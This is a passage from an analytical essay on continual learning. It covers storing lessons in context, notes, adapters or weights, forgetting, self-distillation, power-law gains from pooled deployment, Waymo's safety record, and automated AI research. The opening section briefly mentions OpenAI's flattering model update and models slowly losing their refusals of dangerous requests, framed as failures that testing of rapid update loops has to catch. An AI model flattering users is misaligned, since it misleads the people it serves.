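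Slow deterioration is harder to catch than a sudden fault. Suppose each update makes the model 0.1% worse at refusing dangerous requests. By the earlier calculation, a developer might need millions of examples to detect such a change between one version and the next. After 100 updates, or about three weeks at Cursor's pace, the model would be nearly 10% worse. Comparing each version only with the previous one would probably miss this decline, so the developer also has to compare new versions with a fixed older one.

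Jackson and colleagues describe tests for significant regressions before each release, but no separate safety review. Named models get much more testing. Cursor says Grok 4.6 went through its widest set of tests before release, and that outside organisations tested it extensively afterwards. Outside testers who need weeks to examine a model can't repeat their work every five hours, and by the time their report appears, their findings may no longer apply to the version customers are using.

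Speed also makes a mistake harder to contain. OpenAI took three days to start withdrawing its flattering update. In that time, a five-hour loop would produce 14 further versions, each trained on users' reactions to a faulty predecessor. Going back to the last good version would mean discarding all of them, along with whatever they had learned correctly.

A developer could run short tests on every checkpoint, run the full set once a week, and block any version that behaves too differently from the last version that passed the full set. This would catch large changes quickly and limit the accumulated damage from small ones. Waiting for the full tests before every release would lose most of the method's advantage, because each update would have to come from one large step or from many steps on data from an older version, which is the off-policy training that Cursor built the five-hour loop to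 avoid.

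## Choosing where a deployed model stores what it learns

Cursor's loop puts every lesson into weights that all its customers share, so it needs a lot of data and spreads each mistake widely. A developer can instead keep a lesson in the session's context, in a written note outside the model, or in an adapter, which is a small set of extra weights trained and added to the model.

The best place depends on the lesson. Suppose an agent that handles a company's invoices learns that bills from one supplier need a second signature. Any of the four places can hold this rule, and a note takes the least work. But the agent may also need to learn which late payers respond to a friendly reminder and which pay only after a firm one. An experienced clerk can often tell them apart but would struggle to write down how, so notes can hold only part of that skill.

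| Place | Main cost | What it holds best | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session's context | Fast memory on the chips, separately for each user | Recent work in full detail | The lesson disappears when the session ends or the software shortens it |
| Notes outside the model | Finding and reading them in every session | Facts, rules and procedures | The model misses a note or applies it in the wrong place |
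| Adapter | A training run for each version | Habits and narrow skills | Other skills fade while it is active, and it fits only one base model |
| Main weights | A lot of data, plus full tests of each version | Broad skills that all users need | New lessons damage old ones and are hard to remove |

### How much a context can hold

For every token it reads, a model computes numbers that it uses when processing later tokens. It keeps them in the key-value cache, which is held in the chips' fast memory. In his June 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel gives figures for Llama 3 70B, a 2024 model. The model's cache grows by 320 kilobytes with each token, whereas training compressed 15 trillion tokens into 70 billion 16-bit weights, or 0.075 bits per token. The model therefore stores about 35 million times as much per token in its context as in its weights. Patel thinks this detailed storage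 is why models learn so much faster in context than in training, but the cache takes too much memory to grow indefinitely.

Suppose an agent reads and writes 200,000 tokens each working day. After six months, or 125 working days, it has processed 25 million tokens, and a cache like Llama's would take 8 terabytes, 57 times as much memory as the weights. Each user would need a separate cache, but all users share the weights.

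At about 17 bits per token, the text from the same six months fits into roughly 53 megabytes. Keeping the model's working numbers for all that text ready at once takes much more memory, though many of these numbers are probably redundant. Developers can compress the cache that holds them, or let each new token use only part of it. Patel accepts that such methods work and doesn't think model design is the main obstacle.

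When a context fills up, coding tools usually have the model write a summary and continue from that. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) cites measurements in which such compaction lost 60% of the facts and silently dropped rules about how the model should behave.

### Notes for a model whose weights stay fixed

A model that keeps notes can search for the few that seem relevant instead of holding everything in its context. Tablan and colleagues tested how much an agent can learn this way on 97 customer-service tasks at a simulated bank. The agent has to find the bank's rules in about 700 policy documents and then make the right changes to a database. Each agent went through the full set of tasks four times. After each conversation, it wrote one rule in the form "when this happens, do that", which it could look up later.

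The baseline agent could search the policy documents but kept no notes. With Mistral Large, an open-weight model, notes based only on a verdict of right or wrong raised the success rate to 1.6 times the baseline. When the agent also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure, the rate rose to 2.6 times the baseline. With corrections, the success rate of Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model, rose from 24.8% to 39.7%.

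These are large gains for a method that needs no training. But the same tasks came back each time, so the experiment mainly tests whether an agent can handle a case it has seen before, and gives little evidence about whether it gets better at banking. The notes often failed even on repeated cases. Mistral's baseline agent failed 84 tasks in all four attempts, and with corrections Mistral solved only 22 of these at least once, although it received the right actions after every failure. A single rule may leave out steps that a long task needs, or the agent may not find the rule in time. The feedback was also always correct, unlike feedback from real users, and the team works for a company that sells the memory system.

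One advantage of notes is that other models can use them. Mistral's success rate rose by 22.4 percentage points when it read Sonnet's notes, and Sonnet's rose by 6.6 points when it read Mistral's. (Tablan and colleagues also cite a study in which one model's notes made another perform worse.) A company that changes models can therefore keep its notes, but it would have to train a new adapter. People can also read, correct or delete notes.

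A model can also pay too much attention to a note. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, an essay that is optimistic about notes, gives the example of an irrelevant note about apples. Claude ignores it, but Kimi K2.5 always brings it up. The essay predicts that this problem will shrink as models improve, particularly if developers train them to use notes.

### Why learning a new task can damage an old one

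Lessons that nobody can put into words have to be stored in the model's weights, where they can damage what the model already knows. Researchers first saw this damage, called catastrophic forgetting, in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and Transformer mentions some evidence that it may be worse in larger language models.

A model with two weights can show how new training damages earlier learning. Suppose the model predicts how many weeks customers take to pay. Its prediction is *a* for a domestic invoice and *a* + *b* for a foreign one. It first trains on foreign invoices, which customers pay after 2 weeks, and learns *a* = 1 and *b* = 1. It then trains on domestic invoices, which customers pay after 3 weeks. This raises *a* from 1 to 3 but leaves *b* unchanged, because domestic predictions don't use *b*. The model now predicts domestic invoices correctly, but its prediction for foreign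 ones has risen from 2 weeks to 4.

The model could have handled both tasks, since *a* = 3 and *b* = −1 gets both right. Training didn't find these values because the new data contained no foreign invoices to reveal the growing error. A language model has billions of weights, but many of them also affect several tasks, so training on one task can change the model's behaviour on the others.

### Mixing in old data, and adapters

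The simplest remedy is to mix old examples into the new training data, which researchers call replay. If the second round of training includes some foreign invoices, it produces *a* = 3 and *b* = −1. But the developer has to keep the old data, choose good proportions and pay to process it again. A company that adapts someone else's model may never have had the original data.

Another common remedy is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them, called an adapter. One layer of a model might contain a 4,096 by 4,096 table of weights, or 16.8 million numbers. LoRA builds the correction by multiplying two thinner tables, one 4,096 by 8 and the other 8 by 4,096, so training adjusts only 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many. Transformer compares the size of an adapter to a short iPhone video, so a company could easily store one for each customer.

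In the invoice example, an adapter could add 2 to *a* for domestic invoices, and the software could switch it off for foreign ones. This works only if the software can identify the type of invoice before the model makes a prediction. If the adapter stays on, foreign predictions are as wrong as they would be after ordinary training, although the developer can still remove the adapter.

Something similar seems to have happened in Kongsilp's customer-service experiment, in which a model with 1.7 billion weights trained an adapter every night. In one version, the true outcome decided which conversations it learned from, so all its lessons were correct. Over 30 days, its success rate rose from 28% to 35% on airline tasks but fell from 11% to 6% on retail tasks and from 32% to 10% on telecoms tasks. About 72% of the lessons came from airline tasks, where the model succeeded more often, and none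 came from telecoms. The tests were small, and only the fall in telecoms is clearly larger than the noise. Kongsilp suggests balancing the replayed lessons across skills but has not tested this.

Nightly training can improve a model without ruining it. In the simulated shop, one model with 0.6 billion weights learned from true outcomes for a year. Its score rose from 15 to 64 within two weeks and stayed between 55 and 64. Across all the runs that used true outcomes, though, the models mostly learned the simple skill of finishing a purchase. After two weeks they bought something in 99% of test tasks, up from 19% before training, but the products matched the requests no better than before.

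The later decline of the models that learned from clear user verdicts is harder to explain. Between day 14 and day 60, the scores of the four successful ones fell from 53–60 to 9–22, although at least 90% of their lessons were correct. Models that learned from user verdicts got about two lessons a day, while those that learned from true outcomes got 20 or more.

Kongsilp leaves the cause open, but repetition could explain it. Each night's training went through the latest 40 to 50 lessons twice. At two lessons a day, a model could train on the same lesson about 45 times before newer ones replaced it, compared with four or five times at 20 lessons a day. A model that repeats a few examples so often may fit them too closely and get worse at everything else. Kongsilp proposes limiting a model that learns from true outcomes to two lessons a day, which would be a suitable test of this explanation.

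Better adapters may not help if the model learns from bad feedback. Kongsilp tried four adapter designs, some built to protect earlier learning, on models that judged their own work. With all four designs, the models' scores had fallen more than a quarter below their best by day 14.

### Fast and slow memory

The human brain seems to limit forgetting by dividing the work between two regions. As Transformer explains, the hippocampus stores new memories quickly and with little overlap, while the neocortex changes gradually. Google's Titans design, first published in December 2024, similarly adds a small memory network beside the main model. The main model's weights stay frozen, while the small network updates its weights whenever the input is unexpected. This takes much less memory than a very long context, but a network of fixed size can't store everything.

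Google's Nested Learning, from November 2025, extends this to a chain of memory blocks that change at different speeds. In October 2026, Google Research's *The sleep framework* added a schedule for moving information from the fast blocks to the slow ones. While the model is in use, it keeps new information in the fast blocks. It then stops taking input, activates some unused low-rank modules and trains them to reproduce what the fast blocks held. The new facts get their own weights, so they don't overwrite old ones. The model then clears its temporary memory for the next round.

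Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* describes tests in four settings. In one, a model learned to translate several unfamiliar languages one after another and forgot almost nothing of the earlier ones, while models using ordinary fine-tuning or in-context learning forgot them. In the mathematics test, Google used a model with 8 billion weights. The results are promising, but none of the four tests involves months of work for real customers.

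### Training a model to act as if it remembered a session

*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* points out that current models have two enormous memories, their weights and their context, but no way to transfer information from one to the other. On-policy self-distillation, a method Patel discusses, could make this possible without a new kind of model.

The developer uses the same model as both teacher and student. The teacher has the history of a long session, or notes from it, in its context. The student sees only the task. The student attempts the task, and after each token, training compares the probabilities that the two give to every possible next token and moves the student's towards the teacher's. In the end, the student should behave as if it had read the notes. The training minimises the average, over all tokens, of

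KL( π_student(· | x, y) ‖ π_teacher(· | e, x, y) )

Here x is the task, y is what the student has written so far and e is the experience that only the teacher has. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Suppose the student gives each of two moves in a game a 50% chance of being right, while the teacher, using its notes, gives the first move 90%. The divergence is 0.51. If training raises the student's probability for the first move to 80%, the divergence falls to 0.04.

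Patel prefers this to RL because nobody has to score the result, and because a comparison at every token gives much more guidance than one reward for a whole attempt. He also prefers it to training on transcripts of the sessions, since people get better at a job by drawing a few useful conclusions from their work rather than memorising everything that happened.

After the student makes a mistake, the rest of its attempt follows a path the teacher would never have taken, so the comparison becomes less useful. Patel mentions a fix, in which the teacher rewrites the attempt from the mistake onwards. A teacher that has drawn the wrong conclusion from its session is a harder problem, because training will then build that conclusion into the weights.

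In *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft Research, a different team from the one that built Echo, tested a complete cycle. They used models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights and two text games, Frozen Lake and Sokoban, whose rules the models had to discover by playing. The model first wrote down general lessons from 15 to 50 games. The researchers then used self-distillation to train those lessons into its weights, returned the new version to the games and repeated the process. The model's only feedback was the games' descriptions of what each move had done, without scores or rewards.

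Adding more lessons to the context helped at first, but the gains levelled off. Training the lessons into the weights then raised performance above that level, and the next round started from there. By the third round, the smallest model's answers were about 30% shorter. Distillation on data from another version of the model caused more forgetting on a separate instruction-following test.

Dong, Ye and colleagues attribute the levelling-off to the lessons filling up the context, but they capped the lessons at 8,192 tokens, less than a hundredth of a million-token window. A frontier model with far more room for lessons might have kept improving from notes alone.

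Training the weights also took much more experience than writing the notes did. The model drew the lessons in its notes from at most 50 games, while each round of training used situations from 1,280 or 6,400 games. This fits Patel's view that a developer loses the sample efficiency of in-context learning as soon as it moves lessons into the weights. Most jobs can't supply thousands of similar attempts the way a computer game can.

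### Rehearsing in simulations that the model builds

More speculatively, Patel suggests that the model could make the missing attempts itself. In a process he calls "dreaming", it would build a simulation of the work it has seen, try different approaches there, and update its weights to favour whatever worked. His example is EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari games by playing dozens of simulated games for each step in the real one. He says that after two hours with an unfamiliar game, it would probably beat a human beginner who had played for the same time.

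Suppose the invoice agent deals with 30 late payers in a month and rehearses 50 variations of each case. That gives it 1,500 attempts, almost as many as the 1,600 needed to detect a useful habit in the earlier coding example. But rehearsal has the same limits as other simulated practice, because it adds no new information about how customers behave. If the agent wrongly believes that firm reminders always work, its simulated customers will probably pay when they get one.

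Patel thinks dreaming could become a fourth way to use compute to make models more capable, alongside pretraining, RL and longer reasoning. This would weaken the case for learning from deployment as an alternative to scaling, because a developer short of compute couldn't do much dreaming.

Google also calls one step of its sleep framework dreaming. In that step, the model generates examples that mix knowledge from different fields, a filter selects the useful ones, and the model trains on them. The step doesn't build a simulation of the user's work.

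### Whether weight updates are necessary

Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, replied to Patel that continual learning is mainly a fascinating distraction for researchers. Transformer quotes him as writing that "all we need to do is keep scaling systems" to get something indistinguishable from the way people learn. *Prosaic Continual Learning* similarly predicts that context and stored memories will replace weight updates for most practical purposes, though the training method it proposes is an untested sketch.

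Epoch AI's *the huge potential implications of long context inference* provides some support, reporting that context lengths have been growing 30-fold a year and that models are getting much better at using them. At that rate, a one-million-token window would reach the earlier example's 25 million in just under a year. At threefold a year, it would take nearly three years. The fast rate looks doubtful for the largest windows, since Transformer reports that Google's old Gemini 1.5 Pro could already hold about 2 million tokens, and the later models it mentions hold 1 to 2 million. Epoch AI also warns that long contexts could be too slow or expensive without better hardware and algorithms, and that RL on longer tasks slows down research.

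Patel's second argument would apply even if memory were free. He thinks compression helps people generalise, because they have to keep the main ideas and drop the details. He points to people who can recall random tables of numbers years later but struggle with metaphors and abstractions. This analogy is weak evidence about language models, but Dong, Ye and colleagues did find that lessons extracted from games worked much better than the raw records. Those lessons were notes, so the result supports compression but also shows that a developer can compress experience without changing any weights.

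Storing lessons in the weights has a clearer cost advantage when everyone needs the same ones. If a product handles 10 million sessions a day and each session includes 8,192 tokens of lessons, the model processes about 82 billion extra tokens a day. Training the lessons into the weights avoids this. A rule that matters to one company is cheaper to keep as a note, because the developer would otherwise have to train and test a separate version of the model for that company.

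In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026) compared eight methods, including prompting, context compression, supervised learning and RL, on four kinds of change. No method was best at all of them. Slow trends over time favoured a form of distillation that keeps the model stable, while changes to individual facts favoured online RL. They also argue that researchers have focused too much on managing context and preventing forgetting, when the real aim is for models to become more competent as the world changes.

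Many other results can't settle the dispute because they test methods from only one side. AI Engineer's *continual learning* reports that the first version of Continual Learning Bench compared saved conversations, shortened histories, retrieved memories and notepads, but included no method that updates the weights.

Lambert's view has better support for facts and procedures, because Tablan and colleagues showed that a frontier model improved by using notes. It has less support for skills that are hard to describe, which the study's bank tasks didn't test. But the experiments with weight updates don't establish Patel's view either. Kongsilp's models had at most 1.7 billion weights, and those of Dong, Ye and colleagues had at most 8 billion. The tasks they learned were shopping, customer service and simple games. Cursor updates a far larger model from real use, but it trains one shared model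 on all its customers' use. Nobody seems to have shown publicly that a frontier model can learn a complex job from one organisation's experience, store it in weights and keep its other abilities for months.

### What the large laboratories had released by December 2026

The large laboratories' products mostly rely on context and notes. In June 2026, OpenAI began rolling out Dreaming V3, which iClarified's *OpenAI Launches Dreaming V3 Memory System for ChatGPT* (2026) describes as a memory architecture that should help ChatGPT retain context and personalise its answers. This is very different from what Patel means by dreaming. He guessed that a planned "dreaming" feature in Anthropic's Claude Code would mostly be the model writing files for itself.

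In September, OpenAI introduced Dots, agents that have their own cloud computer and keep working after the user leaves. Shivam, in *Chatbots to always-on AI*, reports that they can retain context across projects, so users don't have to explain the same task again. Meta's Muse agent does much the same, and Google's Gemini Spark can keep working while the user's device is off. These products can become more useful to each user over time, but their makers don't appear to train separate weights for each one.

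Google lets companies adapt Gemini with LoRA through its Vertex AI platform. Each company has to prepare the data and start the training, so the model doesn't learn automatically from its work. Start-ups are trying to go further. One of them, Engram, claims on its website that its models are "always training", and its founders discuss this claim in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*. They think models now need a better understanding of new and changing situations more than raw intelligence. They are describing what their company hopes to sell, and their claims need independent tests.

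The laboratories have good commercial reasons to start with notes. They can serve many customers from one set of weights, test it once and replace it every few months without losing what each customer has stored. But private notes benefit only the customer who has them, and they won't make the underlying model more capable unless the developer also pools lessons across customers or uses the sessions to train its next model.

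## Estimating whether gains from use keep coming or taper off

If a developer pools the lessons from all its customers, every copy of its model can benefit from the experience of every other copy. People can't share experience this way. An experienced engineer can train some apprentices, but each still has to learn most of the job for themselves.

Patel's most optimistic forecast depends on pooling what AI systems learn on different jobs. In his June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he says this could lead to a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion", in which one AI in effect learns every job in the economy at once. He thinks this could happen even if AI systems never start rapidly building smarter successors. In December, he added researcher Beren Millidge's suggestion that specialised agents could do jobs and bring their lessons back to a "hive mind" model, which would distil them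 in batches.

### How the gains could compound

Pooling could also start a feedback loop. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026), Patel expects the best model to attract more users, who give it harder work and more feedback, which improves it further. He therefore thinks the returns to being ahead will accelerate once deployment becomes part of training.

Greenblatt points out that improvement from deployment would be slower if efficient learning needs a lot of compute. A developer would then have millions of sessions to learn from but too few chips to process them, so this path would face the same hardware limits as scaling.

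Pooling is also less useful the more a job differs between companies. If one company requires two signatures on an invoice and another requires one, a shared model can't learn both as general rules. If a fifth of a model's failures come from such local differences, even perfect pooling can cut its failures only fivefold, and each company has to teach its own copy the rest. Patel's own point that much of most jobs is specific to one company is therefore in some tension with the case for pooling.

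### Why the millionth copy may learn little

Patel himself makes the main argument against endless compounding in his December 2025 essay. He expects each of the first 1,000 AI consultants to learn a great deal from being deployed, and the next 1,000 to learn less. He doubts the millionth would see anything important that the other 999,999 had missed, and guesses that the gains will follow a power law in the number of deployed copies.

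A simple model shows what this would mean. Suppose a job has an endless list of possible failures, ranked from the most common to the rarest, and the i-th failure occurs with probability

p_i = c / i^s

Here c makes the probabilities add up to 1, and s, which must be greater than 1, sets how quickly they fall. The AI fails the first time it meets each case, the developer fixes the problem, and it never fails there again. After n uses, the AI has probably met most of the cases with a probability above 1/n, which are those ranked up to about (cn)^(1/s). Adding up the probabilities of all the rarer cases gives the remaining failure rate, which is proportional to

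n^−(1 − 1/s)

Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, derived this result at DeepMind as the simplest possible explanation of why neural networks improve with more training data according to a power law. Novikov (2026), in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*, notes that researchers studying how people learn debugging, assembly and repair had independently found the same formula.

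With s = 2, the AI still fails at about 6.9% of cases after 100 uses, 0.69% after 10,000 and 0.069% after a million. Each tenfold reduction in the failure rate takes 100 times as much use. With s = 1.5, each tenfold reduction takes 1,000 times as much use, because a larger share of the failures are rare ones.

Patel's guess about the consultants fits this formula. If each copy does the same amount of work, then at s = 2, going from 1,000 copies to 2,000 removes 29% of the remaining failures, while going from 999,000 to a million removes only 0.05% of those left at that point.

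The formula also shows the value of pooling cases across copies. Suppose 1,000 copies handle 1,000 cases each. At s = 2, a copy that learns only from its own cases still fails 2.2% of the time, while a model that learns from all million cases fails about 0.07% of the time.

Novikov mainly argues that the shape of such a curve depends much more on the work than on the learner. If a job had exactly 1,000 possible failures, all equally common, the failure rate would fall exponentially with use. The AI would fail in 0.7% of cases after 5,000 uses and in about 0.005% after 10,000. Extra copies would soon have almost nothing left to learn. A routine form-filling job may be close to this, while driving and medical diagnosis probably have long tails of rare cases.

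One reply to Patel is that research and physical work have such long tails of rare cases that even the billionth copy would see something important. This may well be true, but each rare lesson prevents few failures, so a longer tail also means slower progress per use. The reply is more persuasive for research, where one rare discovery can be worth more than thousands of common fixes. If one copy in a million finds a better way to train models, every copy benefits. The formula doesn't account for this because it weights each lesson by how often the case comes up.

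### How fast use would have to grow

Learning from deployment therefore needs exponentially growing input, as scaling does. The next table shows how long a tenfold cut in failures takes at different growth rates. "Use" means the total use the developer has learned from so far, not use per day.

| s | Use needed for a tenfold cut | Years if use grows tenfold a year | Years at threefold | Years at 1.5-fold |
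|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32 times | 1.5 | 3.1 | 8.5 |
| 2 | 100 times | 2.0 | 4.2 | 11.4 |
| 1.5 | 1,000 times | 3.0 | 6.3 | 17.0 |
| 1.2 | 1,000,000 times | 6.0 | 12.6 | 34.1 |

Few public figures show how much work AI models do. Revenue is a crude substitute, and OpenAI's has roughly tripled since 2025, if the figure Axios reported is right. If use grows about threefold a year, a tenfold cut takes roughly four to six years for s between 1.5 and 2. Use may be growing faster than revenue because prices per token tend to fall, but more tokens don't always mean more tasks with useful feedback.

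Such growth can't continue forever, because an agent that already does 1% of a profession's work can increase its yearly use at most a hundredfold unless it creates new demand. After that, its total use grows linearly instead of exponentially, and at s = 2 each further tenfold cut takes 100 times as long as the one before.

The same arithmetic gives a test for Patel's feedback loop. At s = 2, halving the failures takes four times the total use. If customers respond to each halving by using the model four times as much per day, the next halving takes no longer than the last. A smaller increase slows progress, and a larger one speeds it up until customers run out of work to hand over. At s = 1.5, daily use has to rise eightfold with each halving to keep progress steady.

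Most improvements probably don't compound. A company that checks all of an agent's work will still check it when the failure rate drops from 10% to 5%. But once the agent is reliable enough for the company to stop checking, the company may give it far more work. Compounding therefore seems most likely in short bursts, when a model passes such a threshold.

### What changes the curve

The formula assumes that one failure is enough to teach the model, which is far too generous. If the model needs to encounter each case 1,000 times to learn it, reaching any given failure rate takes about 1,000 times as much use. But at s = 2, the next tenfold cut in the failure rate still takes 100 times as much use. A better learning method would therefore give a large one-off gain, after which progress would slow as before.

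Forgetting limits how reliable a learner can become through use. In one of Novikov's models, each time the learner encounters a case, it learns the case with probability w if it didn't know it, and forgets it with probability u if it did. The share of cases the learner knows settles at w / (w + u). With w = 90% and u = 1%, the learner will keep failing at about 1.1% of cases, however long it is used. A developer who wants very high reliability therefore has to nearly eliminate forgetting.

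Generalisation helps the developer, because a neural network that learns to handle one kind of contract may also handle a hundred similar ones. Novikov acknowledges that his model leaves this out, and Hutter's learner only memorises the cases it sees. Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025), in *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, tested networks on artificial data in which complex features are built from simpler ones. For classification, after a long initial phase, the error fell with the same exponent as in Hutter's model. For next-token prediction, the frequency of rare features did not affect how fast the error eventually fell. The formula can therefore hold for networks that do more than memorise, but not for every kind of learning.

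A developer can also make error fall faster by choosing what the model practises. Novikov points out that error can fall exponentially if each example is chosen to remove a fixed share of the remaining uncertainty. Random use can't do this because most of it repeats common cases. A developer that finds one rare failure in deployment could build thousands of variations in simulation instead of waiting for customers to run into them. This favours combining the two paths, using deployment to find out which cases exist and computing power to generate practice on them.

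### The self-driving record

Self-driving cars offer the best long record for testing these ideas because their developers have spent years teaching them to handle rare events. Andrej Karpathy, who worked at Tesla for about five years, told Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* that the work was a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has the first nine, and each additional nine, to 99% and then 99.9%, takes about the same amount of work. He estimates that Tesla's team gained two or three nines while he was there. He expects building software to take the same patience, since a single mistake could leak millions of people's personal data.

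Karpathy was describing how much work each nine takes, while the formula gives how much use it takes. At s = 2, each nine takes 100 times as much use as the one before. Gaining two or three nines in five years from use alone would require total use to grow 6- to 16-fold every year. Engineers can reduce the amount of use needed by deliberately finding rare cases and training the system on them in simulation, but that takes work, which may be why each nine felt equally hard.

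Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, publishes the most detailed figures. It had driven its first million miles without a human driver by February 2023 (Waymo, 2023) and 127 million by September 2025, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025). Waymo reports over 270 million by the end of June 2026, more than double the total nine months earlier.

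The table compares Waymo's crashes with those that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The first figure for injury crashes comes from The Verge Today, and the first for serious injuries comes from a peer-reviewed study covered in eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. The rest come from Waymo's own updates, which use methods and human benchmarks that its researchers published in peer-reviewed journals.

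| Miles without a driver | Fewer crashes with any injury | Fewer crashes with serious injury or death |
|---|---|---|
| 7.1 million | 85% | – |
| 56 million | – | 85% |
| 170 million | 82% | 92% |
| 220 million | 82% | 94% |
| 270 million | 82% | 95% |

Through March 2026, Waymo had 0.71 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.91 for human drivers. These are excellent results, but Waymo's rate did not improve relative to the human rate between the first and last rows, even though total mileage grew 38-fold. At s = 2, that growth should have cut Waymo's injury crashes from 15% of the human rate to 2.4%, but they are at 18%.

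Waymo may still be learning. The cities and the benchmarks have changed since 2023, so the first row is only loosely comparable. Waymo also counts crashes regardless of fault. Of the 142 injury crashes it lists by type, 73 were front-to-rear collisions, where its reduction is only 48%. If other drivers caused many of these by hitting Waymo cars from behind, there is a limit to how many Waymo can avoid by driving better. Without front-to-rear collisions, the reduction is 90%.

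Waymo has also taken on more varied work as its system has improved. By July 2026 it was open to the public in more than 10 cities, and in August it was preparing to test without a driver on freeways around Dallas. A developer that keeps adding new kinds of work can have a flat failure rate even though its system is getting better at each kind. The same could happen with AI agents, because users give better models harder tasks.

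Waymo's figures for serious crashes suggest continued learning, but the improvement could be chance. Between 56 and 270 million miles, its rate of these crashes fell from 15% of the human rate to 5%, faster than the formula gives for s = 2. However, Waymo had only about three such crashes through March 2026, where human drivers would have had about 50. With so few crashes, the true reduction relative to human drivers could be anywhere from about 83% to 99%.

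Even a clear trend wouldn't show how much Waymo learned from the road. Its cars were already much safer than human drivers after 7.1 million driverless miles, about 3% of its present total, so most of that safety must have come from earlier testing with people on board, simulation and engineering. Since then Waymo has gained road experience, improved its hardware and software, and added to its billions of simulated miles. Its published safety figures don't separate the effects of these changes. The shape of the trend wouldn't separate them either, because Novikov shows that several different mechanisms produce learning curves of the same shape. Waymo could isolate the value of road data by training two versions of the same model, one on all its driving records and one on a tenth of them, and comparing them in situations neither had seen.

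The record also shows that exponential growth in use is hard to sustain. Waymo was already driving more than 4 million miles a week when it published its figures for 170 million miles. Between March and June 2026 it added about 50 million, or just under 4 million a week, though the total may leave out newer cities. At that pace, reaching 100 times as much experience would take about 130 years. It would take less than five years if mileage kept growing at its average rate since September 2025. Software can spread faster because a new copy doesn't need a car, but people still have to give it work.

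Quartz (2026) adds that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped, so their success there doesn't show how quickly an AI system would learn the much wider range of tasks in office work.

### Whether usage data has produced a lasting lead

If gains from use compound, a company with far more users should pull away from its competitors. In December 2025, Patel observed that chat engagement and other supposed flywheels had done very little to reduce competition, with the three leading companies taking turns in first place every month or so. He suggested that rumours, reverse engineering and staff moving between companies had prevented a lasting lead. He didn't test this with usage figures, but Cursor's history fits. Cursor had a popular product and still built its model on one from Moonshot.

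By August 2026, Patel expected continual learning to create the advantage that the laboratories had lacked. His two positions are compatible because earlier models didn't learn from a customer's sessions in any lasting way, so a user could start a project with OpenAI's Codex and finish it with Anthropic's Claude Code without losing anything. A model that has spent months learning a company's work is harder to replace. Patel compares switching to firing an experienced employee and training a new one.

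This would help a laboratory keep its customers, but its general model wouldn't necessarily stay ahead. By the earlier formula, a developer with ten times as much total use as a rival has about a third as many failures at s = 2, and about half as many at s = 1.5. If the rival's use triples every year, it reaches the leader's present level in about two years. The leader will have improved further by then, but only at the slow pace of a power law, and the rival may also copy its methods.

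Patel also argues that laboratories will feel pressure to release their best models earlier. Anthropic used Mythos internally from February 2026 but didn't release it to the public until June, and he thinks a delay like this would put a developer at a disadvantage if models learned mainly from deployment. If total use grows threefold a year, four extra months give a developer about 1.4 times as much experience, which at s = 2 removes about 17% of the remaining failures. That lead is worthwhile but hardly decisive. The greater concern is safety, because an earlier release leaves less time for testing.

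Large customers may gain more from personal models than small ones. Patel estimates that serving a model like DeepSeek V3 efficiently means generating more than 2,400 sequences at once. A large company may have enough traffic to run a personal model at that scale, but running one for a single user might take over 100 times as much computing power per answer. Small customers would therefore probably share a model that learns from all of them. The largest customers could afford their own, and the shared model would learn from their experience only if they agreed to share it.

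Patel expects laboratories to bargain with companies for this experience. They might refuse their best models to customers who don't allow training on their sessions, or subsidise those who do, much as Google gives away search. Companies will try to avoid being locked in, but may agree if the alternative is a model that never learns their work.

### Whether slow adoption limits the lessons

Reed thinks the data for most work outside coding can come only from real use, so he expects adoption to determine how capable models can become. If companies take ten years to adopt AI, most of that data will take at least as long to arrive, however many chips the labs have.

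Patel disagrees, and thinks adoption is slow because the models aren't good enough yet. He calls it "cope" to blame companies' slowness in adopting new technology. He borrows an argument from the researcher Steven Byrnes, who points out that skilled immigrants fit into an economy straight away. An AI with human abilities should fit in even more easily, since it could read a company's files in minutes and an employer could copy one that had already proved itself.

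His argument is strongest for models that already learn as well as people do. But a lab that relies on deployment to improve its models needs them to do real work before they can learn that well, and companies have good reason not to give them that work while they are unreliable. Coding models avoided this circular problem because pretraining and simulated practice had already made them useful.

Waymo's expansion suggests that proven ability doesn't bring immediate adoption. It opened its Houston service to people on a waiting list in February 2026 and to everyone only in August, even though its cars had a much better safety record than human drivers. This evidence applies only partly to office software, which doesn't need permits, maps or depots. But banks and hospitals have their own reasons to adopt it slowly, such as liability and confidential records.

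Waymo also shows how a developer can gather experience before customers fully trust its system. Waymo first drives with a specialist on board, then carries its own employees without one, and later opens to the public. Similarly, an insurance company can let an agent draft every decision and have a person approve each one. The company gets feedback for the agent from the start, but how much depends on how many people it can spare to check the agent's work.

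Reed thinks laboratories may do the work themselves rather than wait for slow customers. Instead of selling an agent to insurance companies, a laboratory could start an insurer, keep all the feedback and decide for itself how much to automate. It would not need to persuade existing firms, but it would have to enter one industry after another and still wait for policyholders to make claims.

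## Judging whether AI systems that do AI research would speed up both paths

Its own research is the only business that an AI laboratory can automate without waiting for customers. If AI systems come to do much of that research, methods could improve much faster than they have so far, and forecasts based on past growth in compute or use could be years too late for either path.

### Kokotajlo's reply to Patel

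Daniel Kokotajlo's one serious disagreement with Patel's June 2025 essay was about when AI would learn on the job as people do. Patel gave it even odds by 2032, and Kokotajlo by the end of 2028.

Kokotajlo expects AI to automate coding first, which would speed up work on algorithms and lead to the full automation of AI research, speeding it up again. A method that feels as if it belongs to 2032 would then arrive later in the same year. He doesn't claim to know how anybody will solve continual learning, but if he is right about the speedup, it hardly matters that the problem still needs new discoveries.

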